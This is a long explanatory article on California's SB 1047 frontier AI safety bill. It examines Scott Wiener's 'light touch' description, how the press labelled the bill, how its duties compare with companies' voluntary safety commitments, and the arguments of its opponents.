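# Scott Wiener's description of SB 1047 as a light-touch AI safety bill

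## What Wiener said about the bill, and how the press described it

On 7 February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democrat representing San Francisco in the California State Senate, introduced Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and are expensive to train. Wiener called the bill "light touch" and "common sense", but opponents called it sweeping, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

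The final text of SB 1047 defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, or certain costly modifications of such a model. Developers would have had to adopt and follow a safety and security protocol, a written plan to test the model for "critical harm" and reduce the risk. Critical harm meant disasters such as mass casualties from weapons, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks. Developers would also have needed the means to fully shut down any covered model they still controlled (the press often called this a "kill switch"), and they would have had to take reasonable care, the legal standard for the precautions a sensible party would take. The state Attorney General would have enforced these requirements. The bill also planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers.

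The legislative record reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists ten amended versions of the bill between March and August. The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 30–9 the next day. The bill went to Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. Other sources give different vote totals. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the Assembly vote as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, while Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg on the evening of the vote, gave it as 41–9. The office's follow-up, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gave the last Senate vote as 29–9.

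### Three claims in one answer

On 2 July 2024, the NPR host A Martínez asked Wiener what the bill was for. Wiener called it "a really light touch, basic safety approach", according to the transcript New England Public Media published as *Calif. bill would take steps to ensure AI models won't cause catastrophic events*. He said it covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had already committed to the testing. "So we're simply asking them to do the testing they've agreed to do," he said.

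That answer contains three claims: the duties are light, they apply only to the largest developers, and those developers had already promised to do the tests. Each could be true without the others. Wiener did not make all three in this form at first, and each changed differently over the seven months.

Senator Scott Wiener's office launched the bill with a press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which promised "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards" and "basic precautions" but did not use the words "light touch". Wiener (2024) introduced that phrase on 20 May, the day before the first Senate vote, in a section heading of *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. The letter responded to several weeks of hostile posts on social media, some of which had said that the bill threatened developers with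 prison.

After that, Wiener used the phrase repeatedly. At a town hall before the June amendments, he said "I want this to be light touch", which was more a statement of intent than a description of the bill. *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, in the newsletter Transformer, reported the event. In mid-July, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), in Fortune, quoted him calling the bill "a light touch, basic safety bill". *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported that he told a news conference on 26 August that this "reasonable, light-touch bill" would not "in any way impede innovation". Two days later, his press release on the Assembly vote called it "a light touch, commonsense measure", and his release on the final Senate vote repeated the sentence.

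Between 20 May and 28 August, Wiener used "light touch" to describe at least four substantially different versions of the bill. When Goldman quoted him, developers still had to certify their compliance to a new state division under penalty of perjury. By the August news conference, according to Brice, amendments had removed the new regulator and replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one. The July bill was therefore less light touch than the August bill, but Wiener described both the same way.

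The bill's text moved closer to Wiener's description on the question of who would carry the duties. The February press release already said that they would fall on a "handful" of developers, but the bill as introduced had no cost threshold. It covered models above 10^26 operations and also models below that line with similar general capability, as He (2024) explained in *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*. The $100 million figure in the press release was an estimate of what such training would cost, and the bill did not make it a requirement. In his open letter, Wiener conceded that critics had raised "good faith concerns" about burdens on smaller developers and academics, and said he was exploring changes. At the town hall, he announced that a covered model would have to meet both a computing power threshold and a cost threshold. On 18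 June, he told an Assembly committee that the $100 million floor would stay and would rise with inflation, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

As the year went on, Wiener tied SB 1047 more closely to what AI companies had already promised to do. The February press release noted that "several" developers had made voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises with no legal penalty for breaking them, and added that experts remained worried. The May letter said that companies' existing testing "would substantially meet the requirements of SB 1047". In June Wiener told the Assembly committee that chief executives had gone to Congress and the White House, that companies had gone to South Korea a few weeks before, and that the large labs "all say that they are doing or intend to do" such evaluations. By 5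 August he had dropped the qualifications. On the Lawfare podcast, in Frazier, Wiener and Patja (2024), *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*, he said the bill did "nothing more" than ask the largest labs to do what they had committed to do, which was to test their models and mitigate catastrophic risks. His reply to OpenAI later that month, of which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy, made the same argument and called SB 1047 a "highly reasonable bill". The press release on the Assembly vote said that the bill "codifies commitments" the largest companies had voluntarily made.

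Wiener's May wording, "would substantially meet", was more careful than his later "nothing more" because it allowed for a gap between what companies did and what the law would demand. In the same podcast, he undercut "nothing more" by describing a requirement that is not a safety test. He told the host, Kevin Frazier, that a developer must be able to shut down a model in its possession, and called this "one of the requirements of the bill".

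### What he meant by "light touch"

The open letter explains the phrase mostly by listing what Wiener had refused to put in the bill. "Major voices in the AI space" had promoted three ideas, he wrote, and he had personally rejected each of them:

- a licence, under which a developer would need the state's permission before releasing a frontier model;
- automatic liability, under which a developer would pay for damage its model caused however careful it had been;
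- private lawsuits, under which any member of the public could sue a developer for harm.

Wiener repeated parts of the list all summer. In July he told Kelsey Piper, then a senior writer at Vox, that some chief executives had called for licensing, and that strict, or automatic, liability was "the rule for most product liability". At the town hall he said he had rejected licensing because he did not want the government deciding which models companies could train.

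Some outside evidence supports this account. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, told He in March that the drafters had discussed letting individuals sue for violations. The version introduced in February already left enforcement to the Attorney General. So the decision against private lawsuits, at least, was not a concession to the backlash, which came later.

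The bill required developers to test their models and to act if the tests showed a risk of catastrophe. Wiener stressed that they would have to reduce such a risk, not eliminate it. He also argued that the bill exposed them to less liability than existing law did. Under tort law, anyone harmed by a model of any size can try to sue its developer for negligence, whereas SB 1047 let only the Attorney General sue, and only over the largest models. He told Piper that he had never heard a rebuttal to this. The comparison is fair but incomplete. Wiener notes that the bill would have applied alongside existing rules, so a covered developer would have faced both kinds of liability.

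Wiener also came to describe the Attorney General's powers as more limited. In his May letter, he listed damages after a catastrophe, civil penalties, and a power to stop a company from developing or releasing a model that posed an imminent threat. His next public letter was a reply to the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which dates it to 1 July (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). According to Goldman, he insisted in this letter that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer skipped its safety evaluation or failed to take steps against the risk, "and if a catastrophe then occurs". This description omits the power to act before a catastrophe. According to Brice, Anthropic objected to an earlier version of the bill partly because the Attorney General could sue for negligence even if no disaster had happened.

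Wiener was therefore calling the bill "light touch" in comparison with harsher bills he could have written. His allies sometimes compared it with the risks instead. A supporters' letter that Time reported in August said that SB 1047 was "remarkably light-touch" when judged "relative to the scale of risks we are facing". Ari Kagan of Economic Security California, another co-sponsor, told the Assembly committee in June that critics were asking for "a lighter touch bill".

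### Statements that pull the other way

Wiener sometimes stressed the bill's significance. He told Piper that SB 1047 was "a light-touch bill in a lot of ways", then immediately added, "It's a serious bill, it's a big bill." He called it "impactful" but "not hardcore". When Goldman asked about Newsom, Wiener said his team was in touch with the administration, as it would be for any "big or complicated" bill. Early in the year, before the industry's campaign had gathered force, he argued that SB 1047 was the most ambitious proposal so far in the country, according to a paraphrase by KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster.

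His press releases also present the bill as both light-touch and historic. Both August releases have "landmark" in the headline, and both use "light touch" in the sentence right after one saying that lawmakers had taken a "truly historic step". They also include an endorsement that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in machine learning, had already given for the February launch. Hinton called the bill "very sensible" and said it was critical to have "legislation with real teeth".

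Most of these descriptions are easy to reconcile with "light touch." "Big" and "historic" describe how much the bill matters, and an important bill can still require little of the companies it covers. "Teeth" is harder to reconcile, because it refers to enforcement, which was much of what the industry objected to. Wiener's testimony in June offers the best explanation. He told the committee that even if every company meant to keep its word, nobody could know who would be running it in a year or five years, or what the pressure for profit would be by then. On that view, the duties were modest and familiar, and the point of the law was to make them binding. That position is coherent, though someone who heard only the words "light touch" would not have guessed that the duties were meant to be binding.

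### The words the press chose

Politico followed the bill from the start. Its California Playbook newsletter covered the coming fight over AI on 12 February 2024, and by then Wiener was telling Politico that he hoped to work with the industry. The longer analysis by He, published for Politico's subscribers on 14 March, described SB 1047 as "perhaps the most sweeping" of the many AI proposals before the Legislature and predicted that its "strict guardrails" had the most potential to cause friction with the industry. The article, which came out two months before the open letter, quotes Wiener on getting ahead of the risks but does not include the phrase "light touch". That phrase reached the public through Wiener's letter and press releases, and through NPR, Vox and Fortune.

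He was also describing a stiffer bill than the one the Legislature passed. Under the February text, a first violation could cost a developer 10 percent of what it had spent developing the system, excluding labour, and later violations 30 percent. A court could also order a model deleted. Changes to the bill account for some of the difference between "sweeping" in March and "light touch" in August.

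The amendments do not fully explain the difference between Wiener's description and the press's, because reporters still used strong language after the bill was amended. Reporting on the veto of the final version, NPR (2024) wrote of the "strictest" AI safety law and the "most far-reaching regulations". The Associated Press story, which ABC News ran as *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, used "landmark" and "first-in-the-nation", as Wiener's office had already done. Ghaffary used "controversial". Legislative staff gave the driest description. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for the 2 April hearing, said that the bill required "appropriate safeguards and policies" and set up a state body for oversight.

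The labels "strictest" and "first-in-the-nation" contradict Wiener less than they seem to, because they compare SB 1047 with other American law, while he was comparing it with options he had turned down. In 2024 no state or federal statute required developers to test large models for catastrophic risk, so almost any binding rule would have been the strictest. Few stories put the two comparisons side by side. Fortune (2024) came close on the day of the veto, reporting OpenAI's complaint about burdensome regulation and, two paragraphs later, Wiener's argument that his "light-touch" measure matched commitments OpenAI itself had made.

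## The bill's duties compared with the label and with the companies' pledges

Under the version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would first have had to work out whether its model was covered. Only the cost of computing counted towards the $100 million threshold, not salaries or data, and the developer would have made its own reasonable estimate of that cost using average cloud prices. A company could also become a developer by fine-tuning someone else's covered model (training it further on additional data), but only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027, a state agency would have reset that computing threshold and the main one of 10^26 operations every year, but it could not have changed the dollar figures.

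### Before training

Most of the duties applied before training began. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded attackers. It also had to be able to fully shut down the model, including its training run, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

The bill also specified what the safety and security protocol had to contain. The protocol's requirements had to be objective enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm, explain how those tests allowed for later modifications of the model, and state when the company would order a full shutdown. The company had to make senior staff responsible for compliance. It also had to publish the protocol, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and show the Attorney General the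 full version on request. It had to review the protocol every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

### Before and after release

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records of the tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and make the model's actions traceable. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

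The same rules applied to internal use for any purpose other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company would have had to finish the assessment before using an unreleased model to write code for its other products.

From 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General, with the first due within 30 days of release. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its output) or a model acting without a user's request. Such an event counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

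### Cloud providers, employees and the board

The bill also put duties on businesses that train no models. Anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second had to check customers who used enough computing to train a covered model. (A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.) The operator had to record who the customer was, how they paid and what the computing was for, judge whether they meant to train a covered model, and keep records for seven years. It also had to be able to shut down the customer's resources. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes SB 1047 from its successor, SB 53, by this wider reach, since SB 53 binds only developers.

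Developers and their contractors could not silence or punish an employee who reported a breach to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The protection extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. It also covered warnings about a dangerous model when nobody had broken a law, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply. Developers had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

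A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the yearly regulations on computing thresholds and audits, and the state's guidance on preventing critical harm. How demanding the bill would have been therefore depended partly on rules that nobody had yet written. The governor would have appointed five of the board's members, including one from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, and the Legislature would have appointed the other four.

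### Enforcement, and what changed in August

The amendments of August 2024 dropped the perjury penalty and the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Some of the division's work moved to the existing Government Operations Agency. The amendments also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. An earlier analysis by the California State Assembly shows a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations with no dollar figure.

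The amendments also changed the legal standard. Earlier versions of the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe enough, which a court could have read as a requirement to vouch for the result. The bill's supporters list the change to "reasonable care" in their *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. According to a commentary from Brookings, another Washington think tank, developers already owed reasonable care under tort law, so the bill largely clarified an existing duty. That is a fair description of the standard, but the bill would also have required companies to hire an annual auditor and publish their safety plans, which tort law does not.

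The bill also listed four factors for courts to weigh, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of rivals with similarly powerful models. If the best companies improved their protocols, the others would have had more trouble showing that theirs were reasonable.

The amendment limited the Attorney General's powers less than Brookings describes. Brookings says the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened, a change that Anthropic had asked for. Under the enrolled text, however, the large penalties applied to any violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, even if the harm or threat was below the scale of a critical harm. The harm requirement also didn't apply to injunctions, so the Attorney General could still have asked a court to stop a violation before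 anyone was hurt.

The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) said more accurately that developers would face no civil penalties without actual harm or an imminent risk. There is a small exception, since a company that retaliated against a whistleblower could owe a Labor Code penalty even if its model had hurt no one.

### A $150 million model and an $8 million modification

If a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the model is covered and the company owes every developer duty described above. If it skips an annual audit and nothing dangerous follows, it pays no civil penalty, though the Attorney General could ask a court to order the audit. If a violation causes harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty is 10 percent of the computing cost ($15 million) for the first violation and 30 percent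 ($45 million) for each later one.

The bill capped cloud providers' and auditors' total penalties for related violations at $10 million, but it set no cap on the total for developers. It also let the Attorney General seek damages, including punitive damages, without a cap. After a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage, the company could easily have owed more in damages than in penalties.

Suppose a startup spends $8 million fine-tuning that model. This is below the $10 million floor, so the startup needs no protocol, auditor or shutdown capability, and it cannot be fined as a developer under SB 1047. Ordinary negligence law still applies to it. The company that trained the original model must already have considered in its own testing what later modifications might do.

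The startup would probably have escaped the July version as well. If $150 million buys 10^26 operations, the 3 × 10^25 operations needed to trigger the fine-tuning rule cost $45 million. The August floor mattered more for the future, when cheaper computing might have let an $8 million project reach the computing threshold. It would also have kept small projects exempt if a regulator lowered that threshold.

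### What the companies had already promised

The four companies that Wiener named on NPR (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) had signed two sets of voluntary commitments by then. The first is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft signed it with them in July 2023, eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Where its eight commitments concern particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than any released when it was published.

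The second set of pledges came from the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including the same seven companies as well as Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. The UK published it on 21 May, the day after Wiener's open letter. His claim that the companies had already agreed to the substance of the bill therefore had more support in August than when he first made it.

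The table compares the bill's main duties with the White House text and the Seoul text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Duty in SB 1047 | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for catastrophic risks | Yes, for major public releases | Yes, before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| Secure the model's weights | Yes, for unreleased weights | Yes, for unreleased weights |
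| Publish a safety plan | Partly: reports on major new models | Yes |
| Withhold a model that is too dangerous | No | Yes, by thresholds the company sets |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | No | No |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No, though outsiders help with testing | No |
| Report incidents to the state within 72 hours | No, only to work toward sharing information | No, only to work toward sharing information |
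| File a signed statement of compliance | No | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | No | No |
| Check cloud customers | No | No |

The tests, the security measures and the published plan each closely match a pledge, as does the bar on release, the duty that sounds most severe. In Seoul the companies promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. As written, that promise goes further than SB 1047, which would have let a company go on training and evaluating a dangerous model. But a company that signed in Seoul chose its own thresholds, with advice from governments and others, whereas under the bill a California court could have ruled a risk unreasonable whatever the company thought.

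Most of the duties without a counterpart in the pledges would have let the state check whether a company had done what it said. The Seoul signatories agreed to share some confidential details with their "home governments", but the text defines these as national governments, so California had no claim to those details. The shutdown capability and the cloud checks were also new, but were a different kind of requirement. Wiener's statement that SB 1047 "codifies commitments" is right about the testing and the safety plan, but it leaves out about half of the duties in the table.

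### Why Wiener wanted a law, and how well companies kept their word

Wiener argued that legislation was still needed because nobody could enforce the pledges and some labs took safety less seriously than others. The White House had also called the 2023 commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" when it announced them. The companies said they intended those commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said the Seoul commitments helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". He was hardly neutral, since he also ran the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047.

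There was already some evidence that companies could fall behind on such pledges. At an earlier summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access for pre-release testing.

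The fullest check on the White House pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories had met them. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Meta scored 67 and Apple 13.

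Average scores varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92 percent on watermarking and related measures, partly because those that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. On securing model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another; the lower figure fits the individual scores they report. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk the White House listed.

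These scores measure what companies disclosed, and a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. Still, the testing duties would have added little to what OpenAI and Anthropic could already show. Meta would have had more to do on security, or at least more to show the Attorney General, although Wiener counted it among the companies that had already agreed to the testing. Because outsiders could not tell whether Meta lacked security measures or had only not disclosed them, the case for audits was stronger than "light touch" implied.

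The Seoul signatories had promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. That March, METR (2025), a nonprofit that studies the risks of frontier models, reviewed nine policies published since its previous survey and noted similar documents from IBM and Samsung. So a good number of companies did publish something, but it is harder to establish from outside whether they follow these documents. SB 1047's auditors would have had to report on that.

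### How many models would be covered

When Newsom vetoed the bill, probably no released model was large enough to fall under it. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to have exceeded the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the earlier White House ones.

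A separate table from Epoch AI, which runs to mid-2025, lists 33 models above 10^25 operations. Only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above 10^26. The Claude estimate is speculative, and Epoch thought the true number could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Several other recent models have no estimate because their developers disclosed too little.

In May 2025 Epoch's central projection was that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its slower scenario gave about 10 models and its faster one about 80. Epoch concluded that any rule based on a computing threshold would have to either cover many models or raise the threshold over time. SB 1047 provided for raising the threshold, and the first revised thresholds would have been due by 1 January 2027 if Newsom had signed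 the bill.

The number of covered models could rise without many more companies being covered. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that frontier systems were increasingly concentrated among a small number of organizations, which fits Wiener's reference to a "handful" of developers. The bill's $100 million minimum training cost would also have excluded some models as computing became cheaper. Once a dollar bought more than 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million and no longer be covered. The number of covered models would therefore have grown more slowly than Epoch's counts.

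## The opponents who called the bill sweeping

SB 1047 would have bound only a few developers at first, but many more organisations fought it. By the time Wiener held his town hall, according to Transformer, the bill's opponents included the trade association TechNet, the AI Alliance (which Meta and IBM backed) and partners at Andreessen Horowitz. Politico's newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that another industry group, Chamber of Progress, launched a petition in June. The same month, Y Combinator circulated a letter that more than 130 startup founders signed. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024), Meta warned that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google warned that the state would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. By late August,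 Ghaffary reported, OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

Some prominent researchers opposed the bill too. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told Fortune in July that sensible proposals for AI regulation existed but SB 1047 was "not one of them". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, published an article against it in August.

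Members of Congress rarely intervene in state bills, but Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. On 15 August she asked Newsom to veto the bill, along with seven other House Democrats from California: Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against it the next day.

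An Assembly committee adopted the major amendments on 15 August. Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, Li and Lofgren had criticised an earlier version that included a new regulator, a perjury penalty and a duty of "reasonable assurance". The eight House members also wrote before the committee acted. OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) wrote their August letters about the amended bill.

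### Regulating models instead of uses

The amendments did not satisfy opponents who objected to the bill's whole approach. In a joint letter that the trade association NetChoice (2024) published in late August, they argued that SB 1047 "regulates model development instead of misuse". Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), which announced the letter, called the bill "heavy-handed".

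The complaint is accurate, since most of the bill's duties applied before anyone outside the company had used the model. Andreessen Horowitz argued that this broke with American practice, under which software companies could research and publish largely without regulation until they put a product on the market. The firm added that existing law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks.

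CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), which the chamber and its allies sent to legislators on 23 August, compared the bill to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with their engine, and holding them "automatically liable" for any harm. The comparison is wrong, since the bill required no guarantee and imposed no automatic liability.

Anthropic (2024) had addressed the underlying point in a letter to the Assembly on 23 July. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, the company wrote, courts would rightly not blame the manufacturer, which could not realistically have prevented it. But developers can in principle train an AI model to refuse to help plan an attack, so Anthropic thought they should have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them. This is a good reason to treat AI developers differently from laptop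 makers if the training works and users cannot easily undo it.

CalChamber also objected that the bill measured computing power and cost instead of capability, and so would miss cheaper models that were just as dangerous. In a 1 July letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener (2024) said he understood the concern about the computing threshold, but defended it as a clear way to exempt models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. That answers the worry that the bill covered too many models, but it doesn't address CalChamber's objection.

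### Whether anyone could know what was "reasonable"

On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill's only explanation of "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. This criticism of the July text was fair, and the change to "reasonable care" largely addressed it, because courts have long experience with that standard.

CalChamber was still unsatisfied and asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out a critical harm. The bill allowed release in that case unless the remaining risk was unreasonable. CalChamber also said the definition of critical harm was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns. The definition did include them, but only if they caused enough harm to meet the bill's threshold.

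A better version of the vagueness argument is that courts would have had little established practice to judge developers against. Lofgren (2024) wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers lacked standard tests for critical harm. Anthropic's experience supports her. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy, yet Anthropic reported that first applying it to a product launch "uncovered many ambiguities". Replying to Lofgren on 11 August, Wiener (2024) argued that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything.

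Lofgren went too far when she wrote that the bill required companies to follow guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice objected that the bill did not make the guidance compulsory and that NIST had published some in July. Anthropic, which did not support the bill at the time, also said the bill required companies to "consider" guidance. The NIST document was only a draft, however, so Lofgren was right that the standards were unfinished.

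### Open models

Some companies, notably Meta, let anyone download and modify their models' weights. CalChamber (2024) quoted Li's warning that restrictions on such open models would be a "death knell" for academic AI, and that a kill switch would further discourage students and researchers. Lofgren thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time.

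Wiener replied to Andreessen Horowitz and Lofgren that the shutdown duty did not cover models outside the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this, pointing out that the definition of a full shutdown applied the limit "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives, not to covered models themselves. But the California State Assembly's June analysis shows that "derivative" included an unmodified copy, so the limit would have applied to downloaded copies. Wiener had the better reading, though the drafting was confusing enough to explain the dispute.

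The argument about liability is stronger. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) that a developer could run the proper tests and still be liable for harm after someone else modified its model. He said the bill made anyone who creates anything responsible for "the whole chain of innovation".

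Opponents exaggerated the bill's effect on open models. A developer that took reasonable care would have had a defence, and Gandhi noted that responsibility for the most expensive modifications would have passed to whoever made them. But the original developer would still have had to allow for cheaper modifications, and a company cannot recall weights it has released. If a cheap modification could remove the safeguards, the developer might have had to keep a dangerous model closed. Supporters could defend that result, but the bill was not neutral between open and closed models.

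Lofgren's best evidence was a July report in which another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for now. After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) added that a California law could not keep out a model released in another state, since Californians could still download it.

### Startups and the threat to leave California

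Wiener usually answered concerns about startups by pointing to the bill's $100 million threshold, which counted spending on computing for a single model. Andreessen Horowitz called the threshold "largely meaningless" because several AI startups had raised more than that to pay for training. But a company that raises $100 million has not necessarily spent that much on computing for one model.

The firm also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", but according to the June analysis, only people who used enough computing power on fine-tuning counted as developers. To show how quickly the bill's reach would grow, the firm said at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and Wiener had written a month earlier that no public model had reached 10^26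 operations, so the three models were not examples of what the rule would cover. The firm was right, though, that the fine-tuning rule then had no minimum cost.

Startups had more reason to worry about the bill's indirect effects. Many build on models that larger companies release, and CalChamber argued that startups would lose access to the most capable ones. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted in The Markup that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. The $100 million threshold does not address either concern, because both depend on how large developers would respond to the law.

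Several opponents warned that companies would leave the state. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, and that similar predictions about the state's 2018 privacy law had proved wrong. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the text contained no such rule, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. The June analysis supports the first objection, since it defines a developer simply as a "person" who trains a covered model. Wiener's main reply to the warning therefore depended on how courts would interpret the absence of such a rule.

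Lofgren also said companies might stay but withhold models from Californians. She noted that Meta had just decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. Meta's decision is better evidence than general predictions of an exodus, although California, unlike Europe, was the industry's home as well as a market.

### Whether the risks were real

Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, while discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes were already hurting people. The eight House members repeated the argument to Newsom. After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo proposed controlling the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons rather than the models themselves.

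Wiener replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified such weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. On the harms SB 1047 left out, he listed nine other bills on subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination, and said California's Legislature normally dealt with such problems one bill at a time. Newsom later signed 17 AI-related bills, according to a lawyer Roll Call quoted.

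The critics were right that SB 1047 dealt with disasters that had not happened. That does not show the disasters were unlikely, and a law meant to prevent them has to be passed before they happen. The bill also did not stop California from regulating deepfakes. The disagreement was about how much evidence of a future danger should justify a legal duty, and the text of the bill cannot settle that question.

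### Congress, OpenAI and Pelosi

OpenAI opposed the bill on 21 August, arguing mainly that frontier models were a federal matter. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks concerned national security, that federal agencies had the necessary expertise, and that everyone would be less safe if states competed with those agencies for scarce specialists. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. It suggested that states could legislate on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

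Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, which is nearly right. OpenAI named the safety protocols, the Attorney General's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models, but it objected to a state being in charge of them and did not say that any duty was too heavy. Its letter is therefore weak evidence against the "light touch" description. Wiener had also pointed out to Lofgren that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing, a stricter option, to the US Senate in 2023.

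Wiener wrote that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". Gandhi added that Congress could still override SB 1047 with a federal law. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that they had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal override, but thought the federal interest in AI was too great for the state to go first.

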